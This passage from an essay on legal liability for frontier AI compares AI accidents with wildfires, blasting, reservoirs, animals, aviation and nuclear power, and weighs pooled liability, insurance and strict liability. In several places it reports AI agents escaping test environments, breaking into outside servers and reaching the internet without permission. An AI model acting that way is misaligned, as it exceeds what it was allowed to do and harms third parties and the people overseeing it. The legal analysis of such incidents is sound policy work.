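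The insurer would still have to set a price without any record of past catastrophes. Nuclear insurers began in a similar position, but engineers could study how a reactor's parts might fail and with what consequences. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over which events would count as an AI incident under such a policy. An unplanned release of radiation is fairly easy to recognize, but it is harder to tell whether an agent that got into 41 servers and damaged nothing could easily have caused a catastrophe.

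### Making rival developers share the loss

Friedman, who wrote his proposal as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, would create a pool for AI like the nuclear industry's, but without a fixed cap. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, every other frontier developer would have to help pay the rest. California's wildfire fund also makes utilities share losses, but customers provide half the money, whereas Friedman would make the AI industry provide all of it. Existing law would still decide whether the developer that caused the catastrophe was liable, so under a negligence rule nobody would owe anything if that developer had been careful.

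If four other developers with $450 billion between them also had to pay for the $1 trillion disaster, victims would receive $500 billion instead of $50 billion. The effect on safety would be less direct, because the $200 million precaution would still save the developer running the risk only $25 million a year. But it would save the other four $225 million a year, so they would be better off paying for it themselves or refusing to cooperate with the developer until it took the precaution.

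Friedman's plan is meant to make developers watch one another. He expects them to agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors and share tools for controlling AI systems. A developer now gains little from giving such a tool to a competitor, but under the plan, doing so would reduce the amount it might have to pay. Developers understand one another's work better than a regulator does, and they can react faster.

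The nuclear industry's experience partly supports this. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for property insurance. But the operators also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, so shared liability may not have been the main reason they set it up.

AI developers compete much more fiercely than electric utilities do. They would have to show each other unreleased models and security flaws, and an agreement to delay a dangerous release might break competition law. Friedman would write an exemption into the statute. The exemption would allow useful cooperation, but the largest companies could also use their meetings to agree to slow down a smaller rival.

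Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure the developer's size, so a company that spent $1 billion on better containment would still owe the same share. The formula should also reduce a developer's share for precautions that an auditor can check.

Companies may take more risks if they expect competitors to pay for their accidents. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to have the pool pay only when the responsible developer has nothing left. The pool then can't make that developer less careful than it is now, since it would still lose everything in an accident. He hesitates to insist on this because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with a more reckless company. The pool could instead pay earlier, as a loan. That would keep a valuable company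 in business, but it would also give each developer some hope of surviving a catastrophe it caused.

Even with the pool, half of the $1 trillion goes unpaid in this example. A disaster on that scale would probably also lead investors to abandon the whole industry, destroying much of the other developers' value just as payment came due.

### Extinction

Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an event on the scale of human extinction. Extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no court to order compensation. A developer can therefore expect to pay nothing for causing it, however rich the developer is and whichever liability rule applies.

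Compulsory insurance doesn't help with the risk of extinction, because insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay, and they would pay none after an extinction. An insurer interested only in profit might still refuse to cover a developer that seemed likely to cause large but survivable accidents, and some precautions against those accidents might also prevent extinction. But the insurer would have no financial reason to ask about dangers that would cause no accidents short of extinction.

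Money can influence these decisions only if the developer pays while people are still alive. Weil's punitive damages would make it do so if a smaller accident came first. In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge each developer a regular fee for the risks that no insurer can cover, without waiting for an accident. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including people at the developers, with a method that rewards honest answers, and would spend the money on safety research. The fee has the same weakness as the tax that Weil rejected, because it depends on an uncertain estimate of the risk. If one group of experts thinks a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, the first estimate leads to a fee 100 times as large as the second.

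Shavell pointed out in 1986 that the government can also require precautions directly, or threaten people with prison when the loss of a company's assets is not enough to deter them. A rule against running a dangerous test doesn't depend on what the developer owns, but officials have to know which tests are dangerous and learn of a planned test before it begins.

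## How far the wildfire comparison applies to AI

Wildfire law treats campers, power companies, arsonists and landowners differently, so it has no single rule to apply to AI. Each of these parties has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Fire | AI counterpart | Who would pay under the wildfire rule | Who could face criminal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camper's fire escapes | A developer's test agent escapes | The developer, if it was careless or broke a safety law | The developer, mainly if it was reckless, or criminally negligent and somebody died |
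| A power line ignites dry brush | A released model malfunctions | The developer, without proof of fault for property (in California) but only with it for deaths and injuries | The developer, on the same terms |
| An arsonist uses bought matches | A user misuses a model | The user, and the developer only if it was careless | The user |
| A landowner lets fuel build up | A company leaves its software unpatched | The company may recover less for its own losses, and may owe others if it carelessly lets the harm spread | Usually nobody, apart from fines for breaking specific rules |

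A company that tests hacking agents is less like the camper than like someone who carries out a prescribed burn, since both deliberately start something dangerous inside a boundary, partly to prevent something worse. In California, a neighbour whose house burns in an escaped prescribed burn generally has to prove that whoever set the fire was at fault, and the state waives its firefighting costs if a certified expert approved the plan. An equivalent AI rule might reduce the penalties for an escape if independent experts had approved the test, but still make the developer compensate anyone hurt by its carelessness.

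Even the comparison with burning off brush is too generous to a developer that tests its own model, because the developer created the danger it is measuring, whereas the person burning brush is removing fuel that was already there. In *Litigating Catastrophe*, a study of lawsuits over wildfires and rising seas, Leach (2022) argues that courts should rarely penalize people for trying to reduce a catastrophic risk but should be readier to penalize those who create one.

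California's rule for power lines would work oddly if a state applied it to AI. If a malfunctioning model wrecked a water treatment plant and poisoned 50 people, the developer would have to pay for the plant without proof of fault, but the families of the dead would have to prove negligence. This distinction makes little sense when people fear AI mainly because it could kill them. The rule's requirement that the damage come from a risk inherent in the design suits AI better. Developers choose training methods that sometimes cause malfunctions, even though they don't choose the particular malfunction, much as utilities choose to run wires past trees.

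A shop that sells matches normally isn't liable when a customer burns down a barn. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have similarly ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. But AI developers can try to build models that refuse dangerous requests, whereas a match that lights a stove will also light a barn. Weil draws the same contrast with guns, which work equally well for self-defence and murder. Safeguards in AI models often fail, but a jury could still reasonably expect more of a developer than of a shop selling matches.

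A strict liability law for AI accidents should still reduce the damages of careless victims. In LeRoy Fibre v Chicago, Milwaukee and St Paul Railway (1914), a railroad had carelessly burned flax that a company had stacked near the track. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company was free to use its own land without planning for the railroad's carelessness. Most American courts would now reduce a victim's damages if the victim had also been careless. That seems fairer when a hospital harmed in an AI accident has ignored an urgent security update for a year. It also gives the hospital a reason to install the update. If the update costs $20,000 and prevents $200,000 of expected damage, but the AI developer must pay for all of that damage, the hospital saves nothing by installing it.

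### Five differences between fires and AI accidents

Fire investigators usually have a place to start looking. They traced the Camp Fire to one worn hook, although in Budish's case the experts disagreed about whether a campfire or a smoker started the fire. An AI agent, by contrast, can use stolen login details to attack from anywhere. Porcaro points out that OpenAI took nearly a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI at least had records of what they had done. If the agents had been running on a stranger's copy of an open-weight model, there might have been no records.

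This difference is a reason to treat AI more strictly. In the running example, a careful developer earns $60 million from a release, spends $10 million on precautions and leaves $80 million of expected harm. If victims can trace only half of that harm to the developer, strict liability costs it $40 million, and the release makes a $10 million profit instead of a $30 million loss. Strict liability doesn't solve this by removing the need to prove fault, because victims must still show whose model did the damage. The law could double the damages in the cases victims can trace, or it could require developers to keep logs and presume that a developer whose logs are missing caused the harm.

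People may know which model caused an accident without knowing why it misbehaved. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) counts this as a reason for strict liability, but predicts that English judges will leave the law unchanged because victims of most of the incidents reported so far could sue for negligence.

How badly a wildfire burns depends a great deal on its surroundings. For much of the twentieth century, the U.S. Forest Service tried to put out every fire by ten the next morning, which let dead wood pile up. Leach argues that the spark is relatively unimportant, since lightning could have started the same fire a week or a decade later. The CPUC's recommendations follow similar reasoning. According to Nossaman's *Key Takeaways From The California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report* (2026), they include replacing the wildfire fund with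 a broader "Catastrophe Fund" for victims of any climate-fuelled disaster, including those that utilities didn't cause.

The point about lightning is weaker for power lines than for campfires, because lines tend to fail in high winds, when fires are hardest to stop. A ten-year delay would also matter to residents, who could use the time to clear brush or move away.

The damage from an AI accident also depends on its surroundings, including unpatched software, weak passwords and thousands of businesses relying on the same supplier. But unlike a spark, OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses and worked out how to use them, so more of the damage came from the developer's own product. That is a reason for stricter liability than for fire, at least while few companies can build such agents. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese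 models would match Anthropic's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. If he is right, an escaped agent will become more like one lightning strike among many, because somebody else would soon have used the same weakness. Its victim would still need compensation, but a rule that applied only to American developers would prevent less of the total harm.

The case for strict liability is weaker when someone else chooses to cause the harm. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal chose the victim, so there is more reason to be lenient with the developer than with someone whose own fire escaped. English law already made this distinction in 1401, when a householder could avoid paying for a fire that a stranger had started. The argument doesn't apply to a developer whose own agent escapes, because no outsider chose to attack anyone. It is also weak when the developer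 saw the misuse happening and could have stopped it.

Prescribed burning provides some evidence that the choice of rule also depends on how much the public benefits from a risky activity. In the early 2000s, only four states made people who carried out these burns strictly liable. *Liability, regulation, and endogenous risk* (Yoder, 2008) studied burns that escaped in the United States from 1970 to 2002. Stringent state liability laws and regulations tended to reduce the number and severity of escapes on private land, but not on federal land, where state liability laws don't directly apply. The comparison helps rule out causes such as a run of mild weather, which should have reduced escapes on federal land too. This is better evidence that the law can prevent escapes than anything from California's power lines, though it doesn't separate the effect of liability from that of regulation.

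People can also avoid escapes by burning less. Leach cites research in which greater potential liability led to fewer burns and fewer escapes among private landowners. Each burn a landowner skips leaves fuel for a larger fire later. Developers facing strict liability might similarly run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, and the public would learn less about what their models can do.

Public benefits are a stronger reason for milder liability for safety tests than for ordinary commercial releases. According to an editorial in DT Next, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the people harmed should pay for the damage.

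How the developer released the model affects whether anyone can stop the harm once it starts. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off as soon as it notices a problem, which nobody could do with the Camp Fire. Negligence law handles such cases fairly well, because a court can ask who noticed the problem and what they did next.

A wildfire eventually runs out of fuel, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or, as Ramakrishnan stresses, repair flaws it discovers later. That favours stricter liability for open-weight models. However, a strict rule could suppress valuable safety research that outside researchers can't do without the weights. Developers can reduce the danger by giving a model first to trusted researchers or to the companies that run critical infrastructure, who can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses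 before criminals get access.

### Which reasons for strict liability still apply

California's courts made private utilities strictly liable because the courts saw utilities as similar to public bodies, with customers who could share the losses. Unlike those utilities, a frontier AI developer has no power to take land for its equipment and no state-guaranteed monopoly. The constitutional reason for strict liability therefore does not apply to AI developers, and the argument about sharing losses changes.

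Suppose a developer with 10 million subscribers expects to pay $80 million a year in damages. If its competitors face similar costs, it can charge each subscriber another $8 a year. If the developer then has an accident that costs it $2 billion, it would have to add $200 to each subscription to recover the money, and many subscribers would switch to a competitor that hadn't had an accident. A utility with a loss that large might get its regulator's permission to recover it from customers who can't leave.

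A developer therefore has to spread its losses in advance, through insurance or savings, and victims are worse off if it hasn't. But competition also makes strict liability a better incentive for developers than for utilities. The managers of a Californian utility with a safety certificate can expect customers to cover most of the cost of a fire, whereas a developer's managers know that its shareholders will bear any uninsured loss. Foreign developers that escape liability could weaken this effect by keeping prices low, since liable developers would then struggle to charge customers even for the expected cost of accidents.

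Shavell's argument about the level of activity applies more strongly to AI than to wildfires. A developer can delay a model for a year or never release it, whereas a utility can cut the power on a windy day but can't stop supplying a town altogether. Strict liability is also more useful for encouraging new precautions in AI, because developers still have to invent many of the safeguards they need, while utilities have long known that trimming trees and insulating wires prevents fires.

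The English case Powell v Fall (1880) supports strict liability for fires even when the business that causes them is not a monopoly. Sparks from a traction engine, a steam engine that hauled loads along roads, set fire to a farmer's hay, and the court made the engine's owner pay although he had not been careless. The judge reasoned that if the engine earned too little to pay for the damage it did, the public would be better off without it. This reasoning applies to a competitive business at least as well as to a utility. Ramakrishnan quotes the case as a possible reply to his argument about benefits that a business can't charge for, but his argument is stronger for a general-purpose AI model than for a traction engine.

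*Just Strict Liability* defends strict liability on grounds of fairness instead of economics. It argues that people owe one another human care, and that even a reasonable person wrongs others by handing a task that affects them to something incapable of care, such as dynamite or AI. This argument doesn't depend on who can spread the loss, so it applies to developers as much as to utilities. But a campfire is also incapable of care, and few people would want a careful camper to pay for a whole forest. Treating AI like dynamite and not like a campfire therefore requires a further reason, and the most plausible one is the amount of danger that remains when everyone is careful.

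### Blasting, reservoirs, tigers, aircraft and reactors

Fire is a good comparison for deciding when an AI accident should be a crime, because fire law covers every level of fault from bad luck to arson. It is less helpful for deciding whether a careful developer should pay for the damage. Writers on AI liability usually choose other comparisons, some of which fit that question better.

Blasting is the best comparison for the decision to release a model. A blasting company, like a frontier developer, does something unusual for profit, chooses when to do it and can't remove all the danger. Ordinary people, by contrast, light fires all the time, which is partly why liability for fires depends mostly on how careful they were. But an explosion is over in seconds and its debris lands nearby, so a blasting company can estimate the worst outcome much better than an AI developer can.

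The reservoir in Rylands v Fletcher is a closer match than a wildfire for an AI agent that escapes from a test. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the excavation uncovered five blocked mineshafts, but nobody knew that the shafts were badly filled or that they connected to the neighbour's mine. OpenAI's agents also escaped through a previously unknown flaw, in the software connecting the test to the outside world. Under the modern English rule, the owner must have been able to foresee the general type of harm, but need not have been able to foresee how it would happen. The blog also notes that two reservoir bursts within recent memory had killed more than 300 people, which probably influenced the judges. American judges who now hesitate to extend strict liability to software might become more willing after an AI disaster.

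A tiger is a better comparison than fire for an agent's behaviour, because a tiger can look for a gap in the fence. Animal law is more lenient about domestic animals, whose owners are traditionally strictly liable only once they know, or have reason to know, that the particular animal is unusually dangerous. California and some other states are stricter about dog bites. A similar rule for AI would make a developer strictly liable once tests or earlier incidents had shown that a model tended to break out of its restrictions. It would have covered OpenAI, whose staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, and would not apply to developers whose models had never shown this tendency. But it would give developers another reason not to look for dangerous behaviour, unless the law also required them to test for it.

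Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado cited in DT Next's editorial, points out that lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation in its early days. From the 1920s, many American states made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground even if they had been careful. Most of those states later returned to negligence, as flying became safer and more common. Fire law has no similar example of a strict rule for a technology's dangerous early years. A legislature could do the same for frontier AI by making strict liability expire after ten years unless legislators voted to renew it. That would work well if developers gradually learned to control their models, but each new generation of models may bring dangers that experience with the last one didn't reveal.

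Nuclear power is the best comparison for the largest losses. Wildfires happen every year, so insurers can use long records to set prices, but they have no such records for reactor disasters or AI catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute argues that a single failure of a powerful model could do more harm than any victim, business customer or insurer could absorb. Henson proposes insurance for AI similar to what the Price-Anderson Act requires for nuclear power. Weil objects to copying the Act's cap on liability, because a cap makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims rather than prevent accidents. He adds that regulators know how to make reactors safe but don't yet know how to do the same for frontier AI. A legislature could avoid the cap he objects to by making developers share one another's losses without limiting what they owe, as Friedman proposes.
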